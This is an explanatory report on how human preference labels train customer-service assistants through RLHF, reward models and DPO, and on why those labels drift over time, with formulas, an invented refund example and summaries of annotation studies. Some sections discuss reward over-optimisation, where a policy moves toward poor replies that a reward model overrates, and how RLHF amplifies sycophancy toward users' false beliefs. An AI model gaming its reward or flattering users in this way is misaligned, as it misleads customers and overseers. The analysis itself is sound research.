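# Human feedback in deployed customer-service assistants and its reliability over time

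## How human feedback trains a customer-service assistant

Many companies answer customers with the help of an AI assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text piece by piece. The model does not come with a company's refund rules or tone, and nobody can fully define a good reply, so companies collect human judgements of the assistant's replies and train it on those. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that people supply the measure of success in RLHF and continue to refine it, whereas a designer fixes it in advance in ordinary reinforcement learning.

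A company that keeps retraining its assistant relies on judgements that support staff, paid annotators and customers make over months. If those judgements become less accurate, retraining can pass the errors on to the model. Few companies have published evidence on how accurate these judgements remain over time in customer service, so much of what researchers know about the problem comes from other settings.

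### One refund request, step by step

In an invented example, a customer writes that the zip on her coat has broken and asks for a refund. She bought the coat 40 days ago, and the shop gives refunds within 30 days and exchanges within 60. The assistant drafts two replies. Draft A apologises, explains that the refund period has ended and offers an exchange. Draft B apologises more warmly and promises a refund within five working days. A support agent, the human employee who handles the conversation, reads both and sends A. The software stores the customer's message, the two drafts and the choice as a preference pair, with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which support agents chose between two randomly ordered drafts in much this way.

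Once enough pairs have accumulated, engineers use them to train a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a customer's message and a reply into a single number. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

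Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two drafts, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. The chance that a person picks A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. A gap of zero gives 50%, one point gives 73% and two points give 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs.

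Suppose the reward model already scores A two points above B. If the support agent picks A, the loss on that pair is 0.13 and the scores hardly change. If the agent clicks B by mistake, the loss is 2.13 and the pair's effect on the scores is about seven times as large. Choosing B to correct a real error in the reward model would have the same effect, because the formula does not distinguish corrections from mistakes.

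The formula also doesn't account for who made the choice or when. It assumes that each reply has one underlying strength and that people's choices reflect it with some noise, so a hurried choice at the end of a shift counts as much as a careful one. Annotators often record how much better the preferred draft is, but engineers commonly keep only which draft was chosen and which was rejected. Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength of preference in training, but Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped it after the gains diminished.

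Next comes the assistant model itself, which engineers call the policy. The policy writes replies to customer messages, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Left alone, this process tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only a fitted stand-in for human judgement and some replies score well for bad reasons, such as ever longer apologies. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They maximise the average, over the policy's own replies, of

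r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where x is the customer's message, y the reply, π(y | x) the probability that the updated policy writes that reply, and π_ref(y | x) the probability under the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the updated policy has become twenty times as likely as the starting model to write some reply, and β is 0.1, that reply loses 0.3 points of reward. A larger β holds the policy closer to where it began. What the penalty limits is distance. Had the support agents mostly picked draft B, the policy would still move towards promising refunds that the shop does not owe; it would just not move as far.

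The company then redeploys the updated policy, which drafts replies for new customers, and support agents judge those replies. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that in practice teams repeat the steps or run them all at once. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of preferences, from online RLHF, which collects more preferences during training. An assistant that a company retrains on new pairs is closer to online RLHF. This matters for reliability because last month's labels influence which drafts people see this month.

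### Direct preference training

Engineers can also skip the reward model. The penalised objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the starting model with each reply reweighted by exp(r/β). Turned around, this expresses the reward of a reply as β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, plus a term that is the same for both drafts and cancels when they are compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimises

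−log σ( β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)] )

for a pair in which A was the chosen draft. Each training step raises the probability of A relative to B, measured against the starting model. The policy writes no new replies during training and no separate model scores them, so there is no reinforcement learning in the strict sense. A related method, ORPO, drops the reference model too and adds a small preference term to ordinary training on the chosen reply.

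Direct methods save a lot of effort, and Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with them, using machine-labelled preferences. They have drawbacks for a company with an ageing stock of labels. They usually train on replies that earlier or different models wrote, and Lambert lists this as one suspected reason why they may fall short of online reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that engineers can test a separate reward model in isolation. With DPO, engineers can still compute the implied scores, but these come from the policy itself.

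Published customer-service systems often depart from the textbook loop. The Airbnb team trained its reply model with ORPO. In one of two support systems that T-Tech has described, support agents accept or correct the assistant's suggested next action. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, 2026) add the corrections to ordinary supervised training. They use the agents' decisions to accept or correct to train a critic, a model that estimates whether a critical action, such as sending a message, is correct. The assistant takes such an action alone only if the critic's score clears a threshold. The team also tried preference optimisation on the same feedback but saw no gain, which it attributed to noisy rejections and an uneven mix of actions. T-Tech's other system uses reinforcement learning, but Stoianov,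 Tsymboi and colleagues (*Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, 2026) reward the assistant mainly for making factual claims that its retrieved evidence supports and for covering verified claims from support agents' past replies.

None of these three systems trains its reply model with the full sequence of preference pairs, reward model and reinforcement learning. Findings about that sequence therefore apply to them only in part, mainly where they also fit a model to human judgments.

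Repeated collection of human feedback predates the customer-service projects at Airbnb and T-Tech. Two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, and work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 popularised the present method. According to Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI used comparisons that annotators made offline in 2022, and Anthropic then introduced repeated online feedback loops, which fed new human annotations into its conversational assistants. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, used preferences collected in 14 stages. Lambert's book, in its September 2026 version, describes a typical vendor contract as weekly batches over about six weeks, with more data discarded from the early batches than from later ones. Over the same years, AI models took over much of the labelling, and most popular datasets for direct preference training now use labels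 from a model. The Airbnb and T-Tech projects instead made collecting human feedback part of support staff's daily work.

### Who gives the feedback

Three groups can judge the reply about the coat, and they judge it from different positions.

| Source | Knows | Has reason to | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted annotators | The written instructions and the text on the screen | Finish many items, often for a fee per item | The customer's file, unwritten practice, what happened after the reply |
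| Support agents at work | The rules, the customer's file, how such cases usually end | Settle the case and get on with the next one | Which of their own facts the assistant had access to |
| Customers | Their own problem and whether the reply solved it | Get the refund, or leave without rating anything | The shop's rules, and errors in a reply that sounds right |

Casper and colleagues warn that paying contracted annotators per example gives them an incentive to cut corners. Some knowledge workers now hand such work to chatbots. But care alone would not solve the problem. In a study of text summaries that Casper and colleagues cite, human evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors. Evaluators may also approve a wrong answer because it is worded confidently, as draft B is.

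Support agents know far more, but the assistant may not have access to what they know. Stoianov and colleagues broke 2,760 past replies from T-Tech's referral programme into 8,680 factual claims and checked each against the documents and customer records available to the assistant. Those sources fully supported only 74.8% of the claims. Around half of the rest concerned missing or incomplete customer records. In the coat example, the shop's support agent might correctly pick draft B because a courier note shows that the coat arrived two weeks late, which keeps the refund period open. If the pair is stored without the note, it trains the assistant to promise refunds after 40 days.

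A rejection at work does not always mean that the suggestion was bad, either. Borovkov and colleagues sorted 9,370 rejected suggestions from four days of production, and reviewers read 100 from each broad group to find recurring patterns. They estimated that 37.2% of rejections came from personal preference or optional steps. Acceptance also depended heavily on the kind of action. Support agents accepted 91.7% of suggested chat transfers but only 50.81% of suggested messages to customers, where tone and wording are more a matter of taste. Agents may also accept flawed suggestions, since accepting a passable draft takes less effort than correcting it, but a count of rejections would not show this.

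Customers mostly give feedback through thumbs, survey scores or a further message, which engineers call user signals. A thumbs-up rates one reply rather than comparing two, so it needs a training method made for single ratings or some way of constructing pairs afterwards. Companies pay nothing for this feedback, and Casper and colleagues list the use of free user data among the shortcuts companies take under cost pressure, because the data can be biased or even deliberately poisoned. The coat's owner would probably rate draft B highly on the spot and learn only a week later that no money is coming. Customers' later behaviour can reveal some of these errors. Stoianov and colleagues counted how many customers made contact again within 48 hours, because a closed conversation does not necessarily mean the problem was resolved.

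### Repeatable labels and valid labels

"Reliable" has two meanings that are easy to confuse: repeatable and valid. A label is repeatable if another annotator, or the same one on a later day, would give the item the same label. It is valid if it reflects what the company and the customer need.

Researchers usually report repeatability as agreement. Inter-annotator agreement compares different people on the same items, and self-agreement compares one person on two occasions. Raw percentages flatter lopsided tasks. Support agents at T-Tech accepted about 87% of the assistant's suggested clicks, and two people who each accepted 87% of suggestions at random would agree with each other about 77% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

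κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two random judges get a kappa of zero. Two real judges who agreed on 90% of the same suggestions would get only about 0.56. It is worth checking what a published "agreement" measures, because in the Airbnb pilot it meant how consistent a support agent's annotations were with that agent's actual dealings with the customer, as judged by reviewers.

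Contractors can agree on labels that are all wrong. Suppose the shop sends the coat drafts to ten contractors, with instructions that ask for helpful and courteous replies but leave out the refund periods. All ten choose draft B, and they choose it again when the shop sends the same pair a month later. Agreement is perfect both between contractors and over time, yet draft B promises a refund the customer is not owed, so the shop must either break its rules or go back on its promise. Hiring another hundred contractors on the same instructions would not help, because averaging removes errors that differ between people but not the ones they share. A reward model trained on these labels would even pass a test on held-out labels from the same contractors.

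T-Tech ran into a milder version of this problem. Stoianov and colleagues built an automatic judge of how well replies matched support agents' answer templates and calibrated it against human annotations. It rated one version of the assistant higher in 74.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. In a nine-day trial with live customers, that version closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, compared with 84.4% for the other, and expert reviewers found critical errors in 2.8% of its conversations, compared with 0.9%. The judge had reproduced human preferences well enough to pass calibration, but the version it rated higher did worse with customers. That version had been rewarded in training for matching templates, so its higher rating is unsurprising, and closing a conversation is an imperfect measure of success.

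### Why labels change

Casper and colleagues write the standard model of feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where the label y depends on the human H, the example x and random noise ε. They regard this as a simplification. The formula also has no term for time, which matters to a company that collects labels all year, because labels can shift when the annotator, the cases or the correct answer changes.

Rater drift occurs when the same person, under the same rules, starts to judge the same material differently. A support agent who read every draft closely in the first week may skim by the tenth. This is called annotation fatigue when the amount of earlier labelling causes the loss of care. Careful annotators can drift too. Someone who has read hundreds of warm apologies may come to find a plain one curt. Lambert still lists the effect of repetitive labelling on people's preferences among the field's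 open questions.

A distribution change is a change in the cases that annotators judge. In January, for example, the shop receives gift returns without receipts, which are harder to judge than broken zips. Retraining alone has a similar effect. Once the assistant stops promising refunds the shop does not owe, the two drafts may differ only in wording. Annotators then agree less often, even though they are as careful as before.

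The correct answer can also change. Suppose the shop extends its refund period to 60 days on 1 March. Draft B becomes the right reply to the coat's owner, and support agents who chose A in February choose B in March. The new labels are accurate. The old ones were accurate when the agents gave them, but they now train the assistant to refuse refunds that the shop owes. Self-agreement measured across that date would be lowest among agents who read the announcement and perfect among those who missed it.

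The cause of a problem matters because the remedy for one cause can make another worse. Borovkov and colleagues retrain on a rolling window of recent data. When monitoring flags trouble in one type of case, they return that type to human approval until new feedback has come in. Discarding old labels is right after a change in the refund rules, but if the support agents have instead grown tired, retraining on recent data discards their careful early labels and keeps the careless later ones.

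## Theory: what shifting labels do to the trained model

A support agent who occasionally clicks the wrong draft does less harm than one who begins to favour a certain kind of reply. Random mistakes make good and bad replies harder to tell apart, but a company can compensate for much of this by collecting more labels. Averaging over more labels doesn't remove a consistent bias, because the labels share it, and training can magnify that bias.

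### Random mistakes

Suppose that careful support agents would choose draft A, the correct offer of an exchange for the coat, 80% of the time. Now suppose they click the wrong draft on a fraction e of pairs, whatever the pair contains. If p is the careful preference, the preference in the data is

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

With p = 0.80 and e = 0.10, this gives 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap that fits a preference p is log(p/(1 − p)), so the fitted gap between the drafts shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. Draft A still scores higher, as it would for any e below 0.5, because random flips at those rates move the preference towards 50% but not past it.

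Weakening the KL penalty would undo the damage only if every gap shrank by the same proportion, and large gaps shrink most. At e = 0.10 even a unanimous preference appears as 90% in the data, so no fitted gap can exceed 2.2 points, and replies that everyone would reject lose much of their disadvantage. A reward model also infers preferences between replies that nobody compared from the comparisons people did make, and small errors in near-certain preferences can change those inferences a lot. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which people prefer one reply to a second 99% of the time, and the second to a third 2% of the time. Two models that miss the 99% figure by about one percentage point, in opposite directions, infer that people prefer the first reply to the third 96% and 50% of the time.

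Training experiments mostly support the simple arithmetic. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that as the flip rate rose, reward models' accuracy held steady up to a point while their confidence fell towards 50%. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect on the policy. They treated a large reward model's preferences between summaries and between chat replies as correct, corrupted a chosen share of these labels and trained a smaller model on them with DPO. Below a 30% error rate, a rise of ten percentage points in errors lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting version by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same rise lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at a 45% error rate but made it worse at 50%, and a stronger KL penalty generally did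 not undo the damage.

Given that curve, a company that judges its labels by how well the assistant performs could notice rising errors too late. The assistant might seem almost unaffected while the label error rate climbs from 10% to 30%, then deteriorate quickly. The error rate may be close to that point from the start, since Gao, Alon and Metzler cite an estimate that 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences are wrong.

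Adding more labels improves results, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a much larger reward model. The best quality they could reach grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That square root rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range. The trend persisted when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

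Engineers who know the flip rate can correct for it. Solving the formula above for p gives (0.74 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.80. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the equivalent for DPO, which subtracts a share of the loss with the labels reversed:

[(1 − e) · L(A over B) − e · L(B over A)] / (1 − 2e)

At e = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels then carry no information. In practice nobody knows e. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes a known rate in its theory but tunes it in its experiments by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-back data. If support agents flip 10% of labels but engineers assume 25%, the corrected preference for draft A comes out at 98% instead of 80%. If the rate climbs from month to month, no single value fits both the early and late labels.

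Mistakes also tend to cluster. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), preference noise typically depends on the case, with more disagreement over complex or ambiguous prompts. Disagreement matters little when two drafts are about equally good, but in a long case one draft may contain a clear error that only a careful reader notices. Suppose support agents flip 2% of labels on short questions and 40% on long disputes, and disputes make up a fifth of the work. Overall they flip just under 10%, much as before, but the fitted gap is 1.31 on short questions, close to the true 1.39, and only 0.24 on disputes. The assistant is learning very little about disputes, and the overall error rate doesn't show it.

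Hurried people may also fall back on a habit. If a support agent reads only 60% of pairs and clicks the left-hand draft on the rest, the random ordering that Airbnb used splits those unread clicks evenly between the drafts, and draft A's share falls from 80% to 68%. Random ordering doesn't help if the agent instead clicks the warmer draft, B, on the same 40% of pairs. Draft A's share then falls to 48%, and the reward model favours draft B.

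### Shifts in one direction

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, model a workforce whose judgement changes under strain. Let p₀ be the probability that annotators choose a given reply under normal conditions, f the fraction of labels they give under changed conditions, and d the amount by which those conditions shift the probability. The average preference in the data is then

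p₀ + f · d

This formula does not depend on the number of labels, so collecting more of them makes the estimate more precise but leaves it centered on the wrong value.

Suppose rested support agents are shown two correct replies to the coat's owner, one plain and one warmer, and choose each half the time. If 20% of the labels come from a period of strain, when agents choose the warmer reply 65% of the time, its average share rises from 0.50 to 0.53. The fitted reward gap is then log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, in favor of the warmer reply.

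Policy training enlarges this effect. The ideal policy reweights each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call it λ). An extra 0.12 of reward therefore multiplies the odds of the warm reply over the plain one by exp(0.12/β), which is about 3.3 at β = 0.1 and 11 at β = 0.05. If the starting model wrote the two replies equally often, the trained one would choose the warm reply 77% of the time at β = 0.1 and 92% at β = 0.05. DPO gives the same result if it fits the labels exactly. T-Tech's critic has no such multiplying step, though a small bias in its training data could still push borderline actions over its threshold.

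A shift of three points cannot overturn a clear preference, but a larger shift can, and the change in the assistant may then look sudden. If rested support agents choose the plain reply 60% of the time and strained ones 35%, the plain reply's overall share falls from 57.5% to 47.5% as the strained share of labels grows from 10% to 50%. At β = 0.1, with a starting model that writes both replies equally often, a policy trained on the labels with a 10% strained share would choose the plain reply about 95% of the time. A policy trained on the labels with a 50% strained share would choose it 27% of the time.

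A shift has this effect only if it favours one reply over the other. If an annotator becomes more generous to every draft, both replies in a comparison gain the same amount and the preference stays the same. Which reply annotators prefer also matters more than how strongly they say they prefer it. In tests in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), systematic shifts in the reported strength of preference barely changed the reward model's accuracy. When annotators rate single replies, a uniform shift does not cancel out. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated biased annotators for a model that predicts ratings, and found that consistently scoring up to two points too high or too low did more damage than random errors of about three points.

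The figures of 77% and 92% describe just two replies at the ideal end point of training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove what happens across all the replies a model might write. They study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but their first result covers any trait. If g is 1 for replies with the trait and 0 for the rest, the ideal policy changes the trait's frequency by

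Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

with the covariance and the average taken over the starting model's replies. Warm replies become more common if warmth goes together with high reward there, and rarer if it goes together with low reward. If the starting model almost always writes warm replies, or almost never does, there is usually little change.

When training moves the policy only slightly, the average log-odds that annotators prefer the reply with a trait determines whether the trait becomes more common. The trait can therefore become rarer even if annotators lean towards it on most pairs. Suppose support agents choose the warm draft with 55% probability on nine pairs in ten, and with 1% probability on the tenth, where the warm draft breaks a rule. The average log-odds is −0.28, so training makes warm replies rarer. A few strong rejections can outweigh a mild preference on most pairs, as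 long as annotators stay alert enough to make them.

Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect using public reward models and factual questions in which a user stated a mistaken belief. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than corrections. When the team generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. The experiment shows that reward models can score agreement above correction and that optimisation then makes agreement more common, but it did not trace this bias to particular annotators. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, as a customer does by clicking a thumbs-up.

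### Why 1,000 annotators can count as 48

When annotators label independently, averaging more labels reduces random error. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the standard result that the variance of an average of m such labels is p(1 − p)/m. For an even split (p = 0.5) and 1,000 labels, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points.

But annotators often share a site, a manager and a difficult week. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk account for this with the design effect, a standard correction from survey statistics:

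D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of annotators in a cluster and ρ measures how much more alike their labels are than labels from different clusters. With clusters of 200 and ρ = 0.1, D is 20.9. If each of 1,000 annotators gives one label, the labels carry as much information as about 48 independent ones (1,000/20.9). The typical error grows from 1.6 points with independent labels to 7.2.

Recruiting more annotators at the same sites would add almost no information. Five sites with 2,000 annotators each would be equivalent to 50 independent annotators, hardly more than five sites with 200 each would be. Adding new sites with different managers and schedules would help far more.

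Correlation between annotators changes how much the average varies from one batch of labels to the next, but it does not change f · d, which shifts the value that those averages vary around. A company with independent annotators would measure the warm reply's 53% quite accurately, but with correlated annotators it could easily get 46% or 60% and could not detect a three-point shift. If a model is trained on a single batch that is seven points off by chance, it learns that error just as it would learn a lasting bias, and only later batches would show that the error was due to chance.

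Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis. Their values for f, d and ρ are illustrative, and they did not measure any preference annotators. They note that the correlation among people who label for RLHF has not been measured directly, and that the public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. They suspect that strained annotators come to favour replies that offer immediate emotional validation. The algebra holds whatever causes the shift, but d could be close to zero for support agents who compare two drafts about a coat.

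### Over-optimised reward models

A policy can go wrong even when every label is right. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed this by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised a policy against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the score from the smaller model went on rising. For reinforcement learning they fitted the curve

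R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model and its data.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton discuss two sources of the shortfall. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, choosing high-scoring replies partly selects for replies whose noise happens to be high. In the simplest case, quality rises by only a fraction of the rise in score, equal to the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, the fraction is 80%. More optimisation still improves quality, but by less than it raises the score. They therefore attribute the later fall in quality mainly to the second source, in which the policy moves on to replies unlike those in the training data, where score and quality diverge. *Optimal Use of Preferences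 in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible replies. The reward ranks the two common replies correctly but scores the third, a poor one, highest because of an irrelevant feature. The starting model writes that reply 2% of the time, so ordinary tests would seldom include it, yet strong optimisation shifts the policy towards it.

The usual remedy is to collect fresh labels on the policy's latest replies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derive from their formula that spreading the same total distance d over k rounds of labelling and training adds b · d · log k to the final gold score, assuming that a and b stay constant between rounds and that the distances add up. Extra rounds do not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from independent noise. More importantly for a company whose annotators tire, the labels in this analysis are correct by definition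 in every round. Gao, Schulman and Hilton say that mismatches between labels and what people want lie outside their setting. Weekly retraining therefore repairs the reward model's mistakes only if the new labels are sound.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem in DPO and related methods, with a curve of the same form. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), adds that the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete. The KL penalty does not fully prevent the problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains that if a reward model occasionally gives extremely high scores, a policy can gain an enormous average reward while staying very close to the model it started from.

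In Aouad and colleagues' theory, optimisation can move a policy further from its starting point as the dataset grows, but the KL divergence that the data can support increases only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Each tenfold increase in labels therefore justifies the same modest increase in KL divergence. A company that retrains on a small recent batch should keep the policy closer to its starting point. However, Aouad and colleagues also used labels from a fixed reward model, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

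### Why labels alone do not reveal the cause

Suppose the share of support agents who choose draft A falls from 80% in January to 65% in March. A change in the annotators, the cases or the correct answers could cause this drop.

| What changed | Invented conditions in March | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| The annotators | Tired support agents click the wrong draft on 25% of pairs | 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65 |
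| The cases | The assistant has improved, and in half of cases both drafts are equally good | 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.65 |
| The correct answer | A new rule entitles 25% of customers to a refund, and support agents apply it as consistently as the old one | 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65 |

A reward model that treats these cases alike fits a gap of 0.62 in each. If the support agents are tired, the gap should still be 1.39. If the drafts have become more alike, 0.62 is a fair average. If the rule has changed, draft A is right for three-quarters of customers and wrong for the others, so no single gap fits all customers. Collecting more labels of the same kind would confirm the 65% without showing which case applies.

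Sorting the pairs by type of case would help expose a change in the cases, but it would not separate the effects of tiredness from those of the new rule unless the stored record shows which customers the rule covers. Even if the company knew that tiredness caused the shift, the average would not show how the shift was spread across the labels. A three-point shift could mean that 60% of labels moved by five points each, or that 6% came from people who always click the warm draft. The first group would need retraining, and the second would need replacing.

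Dates give limited help in explaining why labels shift, because the annotators, the cases and the assistant all change over the same months. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes annotator identities, but usually lack records of workload or earlier exposure to distressing material. They warn that proxies such as session length cannot establish a mechanism by themselves. They propose an audit for emotional patterns in models' replies, but say it could not show that the annotators' state caused those patterns.

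Guessing why labels have shifted is risky. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists annotator drift and unusual replies from a changed policy as separate sources of error. It recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for drift, and further data collection for unusual replies. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind of human error damaged the inferred reward far more than the errors themselves did. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that in the worst case even a tiny mistake in the assumed model of human behaviour can produce a large error in the reward. In its experiments, however, the error fell steadily as the assumed model came closer to real behaviour. Both studies inferred rewards from people's actions rather than from comparisons of text, but a company that treats a rule change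 as fatigue makes the same sort of mistake.

To separate the causes of shifting labels, a company has to hold some of them fixed. For example, if the same support agents judge the same two draft replies under the same refund rule in January and March, a change in their choices can't come from new cases or a new correct answer.

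## Studies of people who label or judge for weeks and months

Researchers can test whether annotators' judgments change by showing them the same items again after some weeks or months. They seldom do, because a repeated label costs as much as a new one. Most long studies instead measure how often different people agree on new items, or how one person's decisions vary with the hours worked. The people studied label tweets and photographs, answer medical phone calls or mark exams. None of them compared two customer-service replies, so the results apply to support agents only to the extent that the work is similar.

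### Ten weeks of labelling Setswana tweets

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three annotators who labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets by sentiment. The annotators were undergraduates and native speakers of Setswana, which is spoken mostly in South Africa and Botswana. They practised on 65 tweets in two rounds, discussing their disagreements in between, and then labelled seven batches of 500 between 14 March and 24 May. The possible labels were positive, negative, neutral, mixed and indeterminate. The software recorded the time of every label and hid each annotator's answers from the other two.

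Agreement fell steadily after batch 2. Kappa was 0.92 in batch 1, 0.82 in batch 4, 0.64 in batch 5 and 0.60 in batch 7. This is Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, or 20% for five labels. These values mean that any two annotators gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in batch 1 and 68% in batch 7. The annotators hardly used two of the five labels, so 20% understates how often they would agree by chance. Based on the label proportions in the final dataset, chance agreement is closer to 38%, which lowers kappa in batch 7 to about 0.48. Kappa for the whole dataset is 0.76, which is "excellent" by convention, even though it was 0.64 or lower in each of the last three batches.

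Abdulmumin and colleagues searched the annotation logs for the cause of the drop. Harder tweets do not seem to explain it, at least if length and language are a fair guide to difficulty. Kappa was 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest, and it was the same for tweets that a language classifier rated most likely to be in Setswana as for those it rated more likely to be in another language. Neither measure accounts for irony, though. Most disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and indirect political comment often falls between the two.

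Speed does not explain the drop in agreement either. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds during practice to under 9 by batch 6. But annotators sped up most between batches 1 and 2, when agreement held steady, and agreement dropped most after their speed had levelled off. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they all labelled alike.

Two of the three annotators increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which Abdulmumin and colleagues call autopilot labelling. Across all three, the average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets in practice to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and runs of five or more became more common from batch 5. The longer runs may mean that the two annotators had stopped reading closely, but a later batch with more neutral tweets would also lengthen runs. If labels in the proportions of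 the final dataset were shuffled, the average run would be about 1.6. An annotator who read every tweet carefully and labelled 60% neutral, 33% negative and 7% positive would average 1.9.

The largest difference appeared when the team grouped tweets by the time between the first and last annotator's label:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
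| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that annotators agree best when they label at the same time, because they are similarly alert and read borderline cases similarly. They suggest that coursework led the annotators to work at different times. Batch 5 coincided with end-of-quarter tests, and two annotators finished batch 7 on the day before the university's break from non-academic activities. The team recommends that all annotators complete each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours.

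### Did time apart lower the agreement?

In the early batches, the annotators also labelled each tweet at nearly the same time. The first and last labels on a tweet were less than a day apart on average in batches 1 and 2, compared with more than 20 days in batch 7. Batches 4 to 7 contain 2,000 tweets with an average kappa of about 0.67, and the group labelled more than a day apart contains 2,148 tweets with a kappa of 0.65, so the two groups are probably mostly the same tweets. Anything else that changed between March and May, such as the annotators' motivation or the subjects of the tweets, could therefore have produced the same gap in agreement.

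The time between labels may still affect agreement independently of batch. Average kappa was about 0.92 for tweets labelled within a day and about 0.87 for the practice tweets and batches 1 to 3, so grouping tweets by time span separates good agreement from bad slightly better than grouping them by batch. A cleaner test would compare tweets labelled together with tweets labelled days apart in the same batch. Abdulmumin and colleagues report time spans by tweet and by batch but not this comparison, although they have released the timestamps needed to make it.

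A more serious doubt is whether the near-simultaneous labels were independent. Three people working at their own pace, at 10 or 20 seconds a tweet, would soon be several minutes apart. All three labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another, so they probably started together and kept pace, perhaps in the same room. The software hid their answers from one another, but they could still have talked. They also agreed on about 98% of these tweets, which is surprisingly high for a task where the line between negative and neutral is so unclear. Agreement was no worse for tweets labelled hours apart than for those labelled minutes apart. If a shared way of reading tweets had faded gradually, agreement should have kept falling over those hours. A sudden drop after the first minute fits conversation better, though the group of tweets labelled 1 to 60 minutes apart is small.

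If the annotators did confer, the 0.98 is inflated. Agreement in the later batches may be closer to how well the three agreed when working alone, so their judgement may not have got worse. Putting annotators in the same session would then raise kappa without making the labels more correct, much as contractors with the same incomplete instructions can agree on the wrong reply to the coat's owner.

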